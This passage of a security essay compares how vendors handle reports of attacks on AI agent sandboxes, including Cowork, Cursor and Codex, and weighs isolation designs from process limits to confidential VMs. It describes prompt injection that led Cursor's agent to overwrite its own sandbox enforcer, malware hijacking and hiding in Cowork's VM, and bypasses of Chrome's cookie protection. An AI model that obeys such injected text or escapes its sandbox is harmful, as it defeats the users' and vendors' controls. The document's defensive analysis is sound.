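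Microsoft has the most detailed position. To decide whether a Windows flaw deserves a security update, it asks whether the flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough. A security boundary separates code with different levels of trust, and the vendor commits to defending and repairing that separation. Microsoft lists its boundaries and treats nothing else as one by default. The list includes the separation between users and between ordinary programs and the kernel, but not between administrators and the kernel.

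Armadin's attack is hard to fit into this list. Microsoft defines the virtual machine boundary as protecting guests from each other, not from their host. Windows has a feature called shielded virtual machines that is meant to protect a virtual machine's secrets from malware on the host, but Microsoft does not promise to fix bypasses of it. Microsoft does promise to stop a user or group from opening a named pipe without permission, but Armadin impersonated a program, and the account it used may well have had permission.

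These criteria cover Windows, so they do not bind Anthropic. Microsoft's explanation for shielded virtual machines also concerns attackers with administrator rights, which Armadin's chain may not have needed. Even so, Microsoft, which makes the hypervisor that Cowork uses on Windows, does not promise the protection that Armadin found missing.

Accepting every report of this kind would also commit a vendor to repeated repairs, because each one leaves other routes open to a program that can alter its target. K7 found this when researchers got around three patches in a row. The work would take engineers away from fixing flaws that let attackers onto the computer. A promised defence might persuade people to keep using a computer they ought to wipe.

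### The researchers' argument

Armadin's main objection is that an agent product changes the computer the intruder has reached. Local virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, whose security teams expected them. Cowork puts one on office workers' computers, where Armadin argues it becomes a blind spot for endpoint security products.

An agent may hold permissions and tokens that malware running as the user lacks, such as access to the Documents folder on macOS, so the malware does not have quite all of the user's access.

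*User Profiles* (2025), a study of web browsers, questions the assumption that local malware is too rare or too powerful to be worth resisting. It argues that supply-chain attacks, in which criminals slip malicious code into software that people install deliberately, have changed the kinds of unwanted software that users face. The Nx attack of 2025 is a good example involving agents. The study also shows that a remote attacker could tamper with a browser's stored data through a feature that lets websites work with files on the user's disk. Data that the vendor considered safe from everyone except local malware was therefore open to a weaker attacker.

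Researchers also point to the vendors' own promises. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes its goal as "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach" and says that no user, model or attacker can leak credentials kept out of the sandbox. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cowork received a stronger boundary than Claude Code because its users are less likely to judge shell commands safely. People who cannot judge a command are also unlikely to know which attackers the sandbox is not meant to stop.

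But Anthropic's promise is about what gets out of the sandbox. Armadin showed that someone on the host could get into it, and Anthropic has published nothing that rules this out. The promise is a much better basis for complaints about attacks that start inside the sandbox.

A stronger point in the researchers' favour is that Cowork on Windows has a service running as SYSTEM, which malware in the user's account cannot alter. Chromium argues that an application has nowhere to put a defence that the user's malware cannot reach, but that is largely true only of a program that runs entirely in the user's account. Cowork's service also checks the signature of each program that calls it. An account check would have been enough to keep other users out, so the signature check is hard to explain unless Anthropic wanted to exclude other programs run by the same user. Anthropic nonetheless declined a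 report that showed how to defeat the signature check.

### The three findings compared

The attacker already had code on the host in all three findings, so they are easier to tell apart by what the attacker could do only because the product was there.

| Finding | What the attacker gains | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| File-creation flaw in the Windows service | A possible route from an ordinary account to SYSTEM rights | Fixed in version 1.3834.0 |
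| Armadin's commands to the virtual machine | Root in the guest, no network filter there, and concealment | Declined |
| Altered root image on macOS | Root in the guest at every start, concealment, and possibly folders that macOS would refuse to the malware | No reply, according to AHA! |

The first flaw crosses a boundary that practically every vendor recognises. A September 2013 Microsoft post in Chen's hatchway series discusses a report that began with creating a file in a folder that requires administrative access, so the attacker already needed administrator rights. In Cowork, by contrast, an ordinary user could make the service create a file in such a folder. Chromium's FAQ similarly excludes malware running as the user, but if such malware can abuse a Chrome component, such as the updater, to gain higher rights, that may count as a vulnerability.

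Anthropic reportedly declined Armadin's report because the attack required code on the host, but that cannot be its whole rule, because the Windows flaw it fixed required the same. Both decisions fit a rule that an attack starting with local code counts only if it gives the attacker more power over the host. Malware that used the Windows flaw might have gained SYSTEM privileges, while Armadin gained full control of the guest but, as far as the published account shows, no more power over the host.

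This rule is defensible, but it doesn't account for concealment. It also assumes that the attacker is in the same account as the person using Cowork, which may not be true of Armadin's chain. Nobody has published a test of whether the chain can start from a second ordinary account and reach the first user's session. If it can, it crosses the separation between users, and Anthropic's reason for declining no longer applies.

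By declining the report, Anthropic also seems to have left the chain working for some time. Armadin reported the chain on 20 March. According to SiliconANGLE, the company validated it on version 1.9255.2.0. Anthropic's changelog dates the lower-numbered version 1.7196.0 to 12 May, so the version Armadin tested must have come out later, at least seven weeks after Anthropic's refusal.

The altered image is the hardest of the three to classify. AHA! argues that it turns a single break-in into lasting, hidden access to an environment developers trust, from which an attacker could send out source code and tokens over permitted network routes. The attacker mostly gains concealment, since the malware gets no additional rights on the host. But the malware might also obtain the session's token, which it would otherwise have to take from another program's memory.

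### How the score depends on the premise

AHA! estimated the severity of the image flaw at 8.7 out of 10 using version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines estimates of how easy an attack is and how much damage it would do. The calculation shows where the two sides disagree.

The damage estimate starts from confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), that is, whether the attacker can read data, change it, or stop people from using it. A high loss counts as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0. AHA! rated the first two high and availability low, which gives a combined value of

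ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.849.

The next choice is the scope. It is changed if a flaw in one component does damage in an area that a different security authority controls, and unchanged otherwise. AHA! chose changed. The formula for the impact is then

7.52 × (0.849 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.849 − 0.02)^15 = 5.97.

With unchanged scope, it is simply 6.42 × 0.849 = 5.45.

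The ease-of-attack score is 8.22 multiplied by four factors. For this flaw, three of them are 0.55 because the attacker must be on the machine, 0.77 because the attack is not complex, and 0.85 because the user need not do anything. The fourth reflects the low privileges the attacker needs. It is 0.68 with changed scope, giving a score of 2.01, and 0.62 without, giving 1.83.

If the scope is changed, CVSS also multiplies the sum by 1.08. It always rounds up to the next tenth, and if the impact is zero, the whole score is zero.

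| Premise | Impact | Ease | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA!'s ratings, scope changed | 5.97 | 2.01 | 1.08 × 7.98 = 8.62 | 8.7 |
| AHA!'s ratings, scope unchanged | 5.45 | 1.83 | 7.28 | 7.3 |
| Low loss of confidentiality and integrity only, scope unchanged | 2.51 | 1.83 | 4.34 | 4.4 |
| No gain for the attacker | 0 | 1.83 | Impact is zero | 0 |

The scope arguably changes because the attack starts in the user's account on the host and takes effect inside a guest with its own kernel and accounts. But the guest's disk is a file the user owns, so one could also argue that the same authority controls both sides and the scope is unchanged. The score stays in the "high" band (7.0 to 8.9) either way.

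The disagreement about gain affects the score far more. Under the CVSS 3.1 specification, scorers should count only the increase in access that results from the attack. On the strictest vendor view, malware running as the user could already read and change everything involved, so the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all "none" and the score is 0. AHA! counted access to the shared folders and to the session as a high loss. Both sides would calculate the score correctly and reach opposite results, because they disagree about what access the malware already had.

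The third row is a compromise based on the assumption that the malware gains something, such as a session token or access to a folder macOS would have refused it, but not control over all the data at stake. This seems closer to the evidence than either extreme, but it is still a judgment, since nobody has published a test of the macOS permissions.

CVSS also has no rating for concealment or for surviving a restart, so a company could accept a score of 0 for the altered image and still be right to treat it as urgent. Ranking findings by score alone is a mistake too. MITRE's record gives the Windows flaw 8.5, slightly less than AHA!'s score for the image, although only the Windows flaw plainly leads to more power over the host. The two scores are not comparable anyway, because the 8.5 comes from CVSS 4.0, which uses a different calculation.

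### Decisions that changed

Vendors sometimes reverse their first decision, and the clearest case is Cursor, the AI code editor. Researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, reported two flaws on 19 February 2026. According to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), Cursor rejected both four days later, saying its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, the programs through which an agent connects to outside services such as a project tracker. Cato escalated the reports to Cursor's security team on 26 February, and the team reopened them. Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April, and each later received a severity score of 9.8.

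In Cato's attack, the attacker had no code on the computer and controlled only some of the text that Cursor's agent read, which came from a legitimate server or an ordinary web search. That text could get the agent to write outside the project, where it could replace the program that enforced the sandbox. Cursor first treated the case as if the attacker were already on the machine, but the attacker was outside and got in through the agent.

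Cursor took the same position on another report. Any extension installed in the editor can read the user's login keys, because Cursor stores them in an ordinary database file instead of the operating system's protected store. Paz scores this 8.2 in *CursorJacking*. Cursor replied that an extension is inside the same trust boundary as any other local application.

That reply is right about the extension's power, since extensions run with the user's rights. But Cursor chose where to keep the keys, and a protected store would have made them harder to take. The stolen keys are strictly an added gain, because they would not be on the computer without Cursor. Almost every program that stores a login produces a gain of that sort, so an added gain is a reason to investigate. To be a vulnerability, the attack must also cross a boundary that the vendor promised or should reasonably have provided.

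Anthropic refused SharedRoot in a different way, closing the report as "informative," a label for reports that call for no fix. According to Mynavi News' Japanese article *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026), the reasons were that the attack depends on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and that adopting the Linux fix will solve it.

This conflicts with Anthropic's own design, which Pluto Security found relies on the virtual machine's boundary for security, not on its interior. Such a design has to assume that an attacker may gain root in the guest, and it should still keep the user's disk out of reach. If the disk is protected only while the guest's kernel has no flaws, then the kernel is part of the boundary and its flaws also count as flaws in Cowork.

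The hatchway argument does not help Anthropic here, because SharedRoot starts inside the sandbox and ends on the host, and Cowork's virtual machine exists to block attacks in that direction. In October, more than two months after publication, Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg still described the local machine as "mapping in just the data you explicitly added to your session", in the post that Willison reproduced.

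### When the user has trusted the project

Some refusals to count an attack as a vulnerability depend on something the user agreed to. Forever Security, which tested agents with files planted in the Downloads folder, also examined the browsers built into five coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that a web page or local file got past the browser's protections in all five. In Claude Desktop, VS Code and Codex, a page in a software project could read files anywhere on the disk once the developer clicked a link to it.

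Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project, which their tools ask about before working in a folder. The argument is similar to the one about local malware. A trusted project can usually run its own code with the user's rights when someone builds it, so a page that reads files adds little to what the project can already do.

Forever's Gal Weizman replied that an agent is unusable in a project the user has not trusted, so everyone accepts the prompt, which then gives "zero protection to the user". The high approval rate for Claude Code's requests supports his point. Trusting a project is also a vague decision. A developer may trust a folder so that the agent can summarise it, without meaning to run anything in it. The attacker does gain something in that case, because an ordinary browser would not let a local page read the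 rest of the disk.

Anthropic's decisions seem inconsistent. It declined the report Forever filed on 23 July but accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. Help Net Security does not describe Noma's report, so the two reports may have demonstrated different things. On 29 October, Help Net Security listed only Codex and VS Code as still open, which suggests that Anthropic has since repaired Claude Desktop. OpenAI had not answered the report Forever sent on 27 July.

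Chromium handles consent more precisely. It does not count as a vulnerability a malicious prompt that a user was tricked into pasting, because its AI features treat user input as trusted. It may count text on a web page that makes those features leak information or take harmful actions. By that rule, Cato's attack would count as a vulnerability but Anthropic's phishing exercise with Claude Code would not.

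### App-Bound Encryption in Chrome

Google has tried to resist malware in the user's own account but refuses to guarantee that it can. Chrome encrypts cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to websites. On Windows it used to rely on a system feature that decrypts data for any program running as the same user, so malware could use it to decrypt the cookies.

In July 2024 Google added App-Bound Encryption to Chrome 127 on Windows. A service running as SYSTEM now helps protect the encryption key and records which application the key belongs to. When a program asks for the key, the service checks that the request comes from Chrome. Will Harris of Google's Chrome security team wrote in the announcement that malware would now have to gain SYSTEM rights or inject code into Chrome. Both are easier for security software to notice than opening a file.

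By September 2024, sellers of several programs that steal logins were already advertising ways around the protection. Google responded that it had expected attackers to move to more visible techniques, such as injecting code or reading Chrome's memory. In October 2024, the researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool that recovered the protected data, and in 2025 the security company CyberArk described a way for an ordinary user's program to obtain the cookies without injecting code into Chrome. CyberArk's result was more damaging because it avoided the visible step that Google's argument relied on.

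Cowork's Windows service has much the same structure as Chrome's. It runs as SYSTEM and tries to recognise one program among all those that run as the user. In both, code that gets inside the recognised program inherits its trust. Chrome's experience supports the vendors' claim that such a check is not a guarantee. But it also shows that a vendor can usefully act against same-user malware, for example by forcing it into behaviour that security software can detect. Google did so without first reclassifying the problem as a vulnerability.

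A vendor can promise protection from a stronger attacker when that attacker cannot reach the part that enforces it. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added a category for keys and credentials to its servicing criteria. It now promises to fix flaws that let even an attacker with administrator rights export a private key protected by virtualization-based security, which uses the hypervisor to keep some data away from the ordinary Windows kernel. Similarly, Chromium does not normally treat a user bypassing a company's browser policies as a security problem, but it may on ChromeOS, because the browser and operating system work together to enforce them.

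### Between a vulnerability and no action

Microsoft's criteria avoid a yes-or-no decision, which would force a vendor either to promise a boundary it cannot hold or to do nothing. If the answer to either of its two questions about a report is no, Microsoft by default considers fixing the problem in the next version of Windows but does not issue a security update. It also keeps a list of defence-in-depth features, which are meant to make attacks harder but not to guarantee stopping them, and pays bounties to people who find ways around many of these features.

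Armadin's finding belongs in this middle category, unless the chain works from another user's account. The service could choose the guest's user and network policy itself, and that would be worth doing even if Anthropic never promised to keep local malware out. The root image belongs there too, since checking it before each start would make tampering harder, though it wouldn't be guaranteed to stop an attacker who controls the app. SharedRoot doesn't belong there because it broke the boundary that Cowork's virtual machine was meant to provide. It deserved a fix and an advisory, even though part of the cause was in Linux.

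Researchers can make this decision easier by reporting which account the attack started from and whether it had administrator rights. They should also include the result of the same attempt on a computer without the product, so the vendor can see the difference. For a service that accepts requests from other programs, the most useful extra test is to run the attack from a second ordinary account, because a vendor's reason for excluding same-user malware doesn't apply when one user attacks another.

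## Choosing an isolation design

Every sandbox relies on some parts of the host working correctly, and an attacker who controls one of those parts can usually bypass the sandbox without finding a flaw in it. The best way to compare designs is therefore by which parts of the host each one relies on.

Let T be a design's trusted computing base, and let C(p) be the parts of the computer that an attacker at starting position p controls. The design can protect the sandbox only if the two have nothing in common:

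T ∩ C(p) = ∅.

Even if a design meets this condition, an attacker can still get in through a flaw in T. A design fails the condition against malware in the user's account if it keeps its controls in the user's own files, settings or programs.

### Process limits in the user's account

The lightest design runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host, under the user's own account, and the host's kernel blocks some of their requests. On macOS, the kernel does this through its Seatbelt feature. On Linux, the bubblewrap tool starts a program with a private view of the disk, and the Landlock feature lets a program give up access to files for itself and everything it starts. Prasakis classes the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and xAI's Grok Build as designs without a separate kernel.

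Sandlock, the Linux sandbox by Wang and Zheng, divides enforcement between the kernel and a supervisor. The kernel alone enforces rules that can be settled before a command starts, such as which folders it may write to. Other rules depend on what the command does while it runs, such as which server it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the request and notifies the supervisor, which copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the command cannot swap the address after the check. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

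Sandlock adds little overhead. On a Linux workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, while Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same small program. The Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as without a sandbox. A short message and reply between two sandboxed programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20 when the supervisor handled the connection, a delay too small to notice in an agent that waits seconds for its model.

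Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks, such as an attempt to read a file outside the permitted folders, and all ten had the intended result. The sandboxed program made every attempt, so the checks did not test interference from the host, which their threat model largely leaves out. For hostile code from many customers, they recommend a small virtual machine instead.

The supervisor and the agent program both run in the user's account, so the condition fails for malware running in that account. Yama, a Linux security feature, can stop one program from taking control of an unrelated one through the debugging interface, but it doesn't stop malware from changing the rules that the agent program gives to the sandbox. Sandlock also needs the debugging interface to inspect a command's arguments safely, and it refuses the command if Yama blocks that access.

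Even so, malware gains little by attacking this kind of sandbox. The confined commands have no more rights than the user, and endpoint detection software can watch them like any other process, so the sandbox gives an intruder no new place to hide. It is weaker than a virtual machine, though, at containing hostile code that runs inside it.

Another ordinary user account normally cannot interfere with the sandbox, and a web page cannot reach it unless the product runs a local server. A hostile project can access only the files and network addresses that the rules permit, but it may still plant files that host programs run later.

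### Codex on Windows

Windows has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt that suited OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so OpenAI built one from several Windows features. Wiesen reports in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the Windows version had no sandbox in September 2025, so users had to either approve nearly every command or let all of them run unchecked.

OpenAI considered three existing features, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits an app that knows in advance what it needs, but a coding agent may start almost any tool. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine that would have separated Codex from the user's real project and tools, and it is missing from Home editions of Windows.

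The third was integrity levels, a ranking of trust that Windows uses to stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. OpenAI could have run commands at low integrity and marked the project folder as low integrity too. That would have protected the host from the agent, but it would also have let every other low-integrity program on the computer write to the project.

**The double check on writes.** Windows attaches a token to each process, which records the account it runs under and the groups that account belongs to. Each of these has a security identifier (SID), and software can create a SID that belongs to no real user. OpenAI created one called sandbox-write and gave it permission to write to the project folder and any other folders the user had configured. Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice:

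write succeeds = (the account may write) and (Everyone, the login session or sandbox-write may write).

| Where the command tries to write | Does the account have permission? | Does a listed identity have permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file in the project | Yes | Yes, sandbox-write | Succeeds |
| The project's Git data | Yes | No, setup denies it to sandbox-write | Fails |
| The user's Documents folder | Yes | No | Fails |
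| A Windows system folder | No | No | Fails |
| A folder that everyone may write to | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Succeeds |

The last row follows from the rule, though Wiesen does not discuss it. An assessor should look for such folders, since some installers create them. Setup also denies sandbox-write access to two project folders that hold files for Codex and other agents.

**The advisory network block.** OpenAI wanted the first version of the Codex sandbox to work without administrator rights, which ruled out a firewall rule. Codex instead changed the settings that programs inherit when they start. It sent web traffic to an address where nothing was listening, made Git's encrypted connections fail immediately, and put dummy copies of two remote-login tools ahead of the real ones in the search order. This blocked ordinary developer tools, but a program could ignore the settings and open its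 own connection. Wiesen therefore calls the block "advisory" and says it was not meant to withstand hostile code.

A firewall rule would have worked against such programs, but Windows Firewall couldn't single out the sandboxed commands. A rule for codex.exe would not have covered the Git or Python processes it started, and a rule for Python would have blocked all the user's other Python programs. A rule for the user's account would have blocked the user's own network access. The firewall also cannot match an identity like sandbox-write.

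**Two dedicated accounts.** OpenAI therefore gave up the requirement to avoid administrator rights and had setup create two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the first. A command now runs as follows:

1. The controller, codex.exe, runs as the real user and decides to run a command.
2. It signs in to one of the two accounts and starts a small program there, called the command runner.
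3. The runner creates a write-restricted token for that account.
4. The runner starts the command with that token, so both the double check and the account's firewall rule apply.

The runner exists because Windows did not reliably let codex.exe start a restricted process in another account directly.

Codex is supposed to read files almost anywhere, but the new accounts could not read the user's profile folder, so setup grants them read access. The firewall rule is therefore the main protection against leaking secrets. A command in the offline account may be able to read a login key but cannot send it out directly, while a command in the online account might be able to read the key and send it out.

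The design requires an administrator prompt at setup and permission changes on the user's real folders, which can be slow. It also has four separate components to maintain.

Codex stores the passwords of its two sandbox accounts with the Windows Data Protection API, in a place those accounts cannot read. That protects the passwords from the agent's commands. But codex.exe has to use them while running as the real user, so malware in that user's account can probably obtain them too. Chrome's cookies had the same weakness before App-Bound Encryption. The malware can also edit the configuration file that lists the writable folders, or interfere with codex.exe itself.

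Malware would still gain little from the two accounts, which have no more access to the user's files than it does. Activity under their names might confuse an investigator, though. Codex also seems safer than Cowork in one respect. Wiesen describes a setup program that asks for administrator rights when needed, and no permanent service with SYSTEM rights for malware to call. But the setup program changes permissions on folders the user controls, so an assessor should test how it handles links, which was the weakness in Cowork's service.

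Another ordinary account is shut out unless it obtains the passwords. An administrator can change the firewall rule, the permissions and the program.

### Agent accounts and containers in Windows

Microsoft is building this kind of separation into Windows. In its agent workspace, an agent has its own account and its own Windows session, with a desktop separate from the user's (Microsoft, 2025). In December 2025 this was an experimental feature for people testing early versions of Windows, and it was off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, but doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

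An agent in the workspace can request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The user can always allow access, decide each time or refuse. Agent accounts can also open any folder that all signed-in users can open, and by default they can use the programs installed for all users.

Under one of Microsoft's principles for the feature, administrators and system accounts "should not have special access to an agent", and only the owner should. This applies directly to inward attacks, but it is only a goal, and it would not help against malware that runs as the owner.

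On 2 June 2026 Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a developer kit in which one policy can control several kinds of isolation. The preview was not ready to contain hostile code. Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026 Microsoft Sets Up Windows as an OS* (2026) noted a warning in the project's repository that no MXC profile should yet be treated as a security boundary. That month Microsoft also listed features missing on Windows, including blocking outbound traffic and filtering it by destination.

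MXC became generally available on 7 October. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* lists four kinds of container, one of them still experimental:

| Container | How it separates the agent | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on a process, using AppContainer mechanisms on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux | Available |
| Session | A separate Windows account, desktop and clipboard | Available on Windows only |
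| Linux | A container in the Windows Subsystem for Linux | Available |
| Micro-VM | A small virtual machine | Experimental |

ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* describes the mechanisms in the first row. OpenAI had rejected AppContainer because a coding agent's needs are hard to list in advance. MXC partly addresses this problem by letting a developer run a process container in a learning mode, which blocks and records forbidden actions, or a permissive mode, which records them but lets them through. The developer then uses the record to write a policy. An assessor should check that nobody has left the permissive mode on.

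Clubic reports that GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex both support MXC, so a given Codex installation may no longer use exactly the arrangement Wiesen described. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says OpenClaw can also run its gateway with MXC. If a web page took over that gateway, as in ClawJacked, MXC should limit it to what the container's policy allows, although the page could still use any outside services connected to the agent.

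Microsoft says that the container's policy stays outside the agent's control, so generated code cannot grant itself more access. But malware in the user's account runs outside the container, and if the policy is in a file the user can edit, the malware can probably change it before the next session. Millward (2026) reported on 9 October in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that companies would "soon" be able to manage process containers through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Policies set that way should be much harder for same-user malware to change.

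Session containers offer the most protection against an attacker already on the machine. Microsoft says the separate session reduces fake windows, injected keystrokes and leaks between the two desktops. This should make it harder for malware on the user's desktop to type into the agent's programs or read its screen. Windows also records the agent's actions under the agent's own identity, which helps investigators tell them from the user's. But if malware gives the agent its instructions, Windows will still record the resulting actions as the agent's.

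General availability does not mean that Microsoft treats a container as a security boundary whose flaws it promises to fix. Companies that need such a promise should check whether Microsoft's servicing criteria cover the kind of container they use, and test its file and network limits on their installed version of Windows.

### Virtual machines on the user's computer

A local virtual machine is usually the stronger choice against attacks from inside the sandbox, because hostile code there attacks the virtual machine's kernel instead of the host's. But the hypervisor, the disk image, the control channel and the app remain on the host. Cowork's local mode uses a local virtual machine, and Prasakis built a simpler one, SideKernel, for Claude Code on the Mac.

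When the user types one command, SideKernel starts a small Linux virtual machine with Apple's Virtualization framework and shares the current folder with it. The kernel and basic system files have fixed SHA-256 hashes. A proxy on the host adds the user's Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so the virtual machine doesn't keep them. This is safer than Cowork's check, which runs inside the virtual machine.

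SideKernel also shows how convenience creates new openings between the host and the guest:

| Convenience | What it may let an attacker do |
|---|---|
| Copies the user's Claude skills, plug-ins and agents into each session | Malware on the host can plant instructions that every session loads |
| Saves installed software in a personal image | Malware on the host may alter it, and no published hash can match it |
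| Makes servers in the guest reachable on the host automatically | Hostile guest code can offer services to the host, and web pages may try to reach them |
| Lets the user paste text and images between the two | Anything that controls the user's clipboard can influence what the agent receives |

Prasakis identifies the risk of a hostile agent opening ports. The other entries are inferences from the design. The fixed hashes would catch a tampered system image only if SideKernel checks them at each start. An assessor should also find out whether other programs on the host can use the credential proxy. SideKernel has not had a formal security review, and Prasakis lists logging as a planned feature.

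Prasakis evaluated ease-of-use features and did not measure speed. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests, and three other products passed 12. Each test checked whether a product had a built-in way of doing something, such as copying a file, and Prasakis was both the developer and the judge. As a rough guide to the delay, Wang and Zheng put the start-up time of Firecracker, a small virtual machine that cloud providers use, at about 100 milliseconds, compared with 6 for Sandlock. An agent in a Linux guest also cannot test native Mac apps.

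These drawbacks matter because many developers use no separate sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using an isolation environment, 7 had stopped and 35 had never used one. Among the 35, 21 had never considered using one and 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort. The most common difficulties for current and former users were networking and having to set everything up again, with 8 mentions each.

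The survey was informal and recruited through personal and university contacts. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real figure to be lower. But 7 of the 35 said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some people counted as having no sandbox may have process limits. Either way, a sandbox only protects people while it is on, so a slightly weaker design that they leave on may be the better choice.

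Malware in the user's account may be able to command a local virtual machine or change its files, as Armadin and Manning showed with Cowork. It may also be able to hide inside the virtual machine, whereas process limits give it no such hiding place. A company that relies on endpoint detection should choose a virtual machine only if it can also monitor activity inside it. A second ordinary account can do whatever the control channel allows.

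### Running the agent on another computer

Remote execution runs the sandbox on the provider's systems instead of the laptop, so malware on the laptop cannot replace the disk image or call the service that runs the virtual machine. Even an attacker who controls the laptop's kernel would need a separate flaw in the provider's systems to alter the sandbox.

The attacker still has the user's login. Malware that can use it, or operate the signed-in app, can probably start cloud sessions in the user's name and give them instructions. Cowork runs connectors on Anthropic's servers and keeps their tokens out of the sandbox, but someone directing a session could still use the connectors within the user's permissions. The session also continues after the laptop closes, so a task that malware started could keep running after the malware loses access to the computer.

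The other remaining weakness is the link back to the laptop. Anthropic's cloud sessions still reach local files, the browser and the screen through the desktop app. Malware running as the user can change files in the connected folders before the app sends them, and may also be able to interfere with the app's checks.

Companies can reduce both weaknesses. Anthropic lets them require an enrolled device and a recent sign-in, which should stop someone from using a stolen login on another computer but probably does much less against malware on the enrolled laptop. Companies can also turn off permanent approvals, so that users must confirm each sensitive action, and disable local connectors, leaving only the file tools for connected folders.

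Windows 365 for Agents takes a similar approach with a complete Windows computer in the cloud. Microsoft announced its general availability in June 2026 and said that a compromised agent would affect only a disposable cloud machine. That claim covers attacks that spread outward from the agent. If the person directing the agent uses a compromised laptop, the attacker may still be able to send the agent instructions.

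Remote execution has drawbacks that speed tests don't measure. The provider becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the company's endpoint detection software cannot monitor the session. Keeping Cowork's cloud sandboxes off the company's private network limits the damage a compromised sandbox can do, but it also rules out tasks that need that network.

For most people worried about malware on their own laptop, running the sandbox on a separate machine is still the strongest protection available for it. This makes the login more important, because an attacker who can use it can start work on a machine they could not otherwise reach.

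### Confidential virtual machines

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and a small amount of trusted firmware prevent the host's system software from reading or changing protected memory. The host still decides when the virtual machine runs. A confidential virtual machine is the only local design here that aims to withstand an attacker in the host's kernel or hypervisor.

In *Airlock* (2026), Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft apply the idea to AI agents. They assume that the agent and the host may both be malicious and may work together. Their design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) and is intended for devices including laptops and phones.

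Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines. The agent works in the first, and the second, the Airlock VM, holds the file and network rules, the real credentials and the log. A single confidential VM would protect the agent from the host, but an agent that became root in it could still disable the rules.

1. Each virtual machine has a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its starting software.
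2. The firmware checks both policies, gives the two machines a region of shared memory, and stops the agent's machine from sharing any memory with the host.
3. The agent's file and network requests travel through the shared memory to the Airlock VM, which checks each one, carries it out if the rules allow it and records it.
4. The agent holds only dummy credentials. The Airlock VM replaces them with the real ones in approved requests.

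The firmware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software started and under which policies. A remote party can check it without trusting the host. Ordinary local virtual machines lack this protection against an altered image.

The Airlock VM sends its records to a ledger service outside the computer. The ledger accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so existing records survive if an attacker later takes over the VM. New encrypted web connections wait until the ledger has recorded them, but file access does not wait.

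#### Measured costs

No commercial processor with CCA was available when the team wrote the paper, so they used an emulator to check that Airlock worked and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the protected mode in software. They compared Airlock with the same agent software in a single confidential virtual machine, running 12 tasks six times each.

| Measure | Single virtual machine | Airlock |
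|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (7% more) |
| Part of that time spent on local work | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds (33% more) |
| Average time per task with the external ledger | Not applicable | 95.0 seconds |

With the ledger, a task took about 11% longer than in the single virtual machine. Most of the added time came from a 259-millisecond wait for each new encrypted connection, and an average task opened 14.6 of them. Data moved between the agent and its supervisor 51% to 70% more slowly than in the single virtual machine. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately slowed by 35%.

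The delay for the user is modest because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. But the baseline was already a confidential virtual machine, so the figures exclude the overhead of moving to one from an ordinary process or virtual machine. The tests also used imitation hardware, so results on real processors may differ. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real processors. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

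#### What Airlock excludes

The design does not cover physical attacks or flaws in the processor and its firmware. The host can refuse to run the virtual machines. Hidden signals through timing or shared hardware remain possible, and stored files need separate protection against an attacker who restores an old copy. The trusted computing base includes the whole Airlock VM, with its kernel and the software that checks requests.

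On a laptop, the most important assumption is that the user's rules and credentials arrive through an authenticated route. If the user types them on a computer whose kernel the attacker controls, the attacker may be able to change the rules before Airlock receives them. A request can be authenticated as coming from the user's session even if the user didn't write it. An organisation could avoid part of this problem by setting the rules from another machine.

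An attacker could also hide inside a confidential virtual machine. Airlock's log helps because it records files and connections from outside the agent's reach, but it does not record everything the agent computes.

### False input from a compromised desktop

All these designs try to control what the agent can reach, but an attacker on the desktop can mislead the agent without extending its reach. Suppose an employee asks an agent to total a folder of receipts and email the result to the finance department. Malware changes one amount before the agent opens the file. Every permission check succeeds and the sandbox works as designed, but the finance department receives the wrong total.

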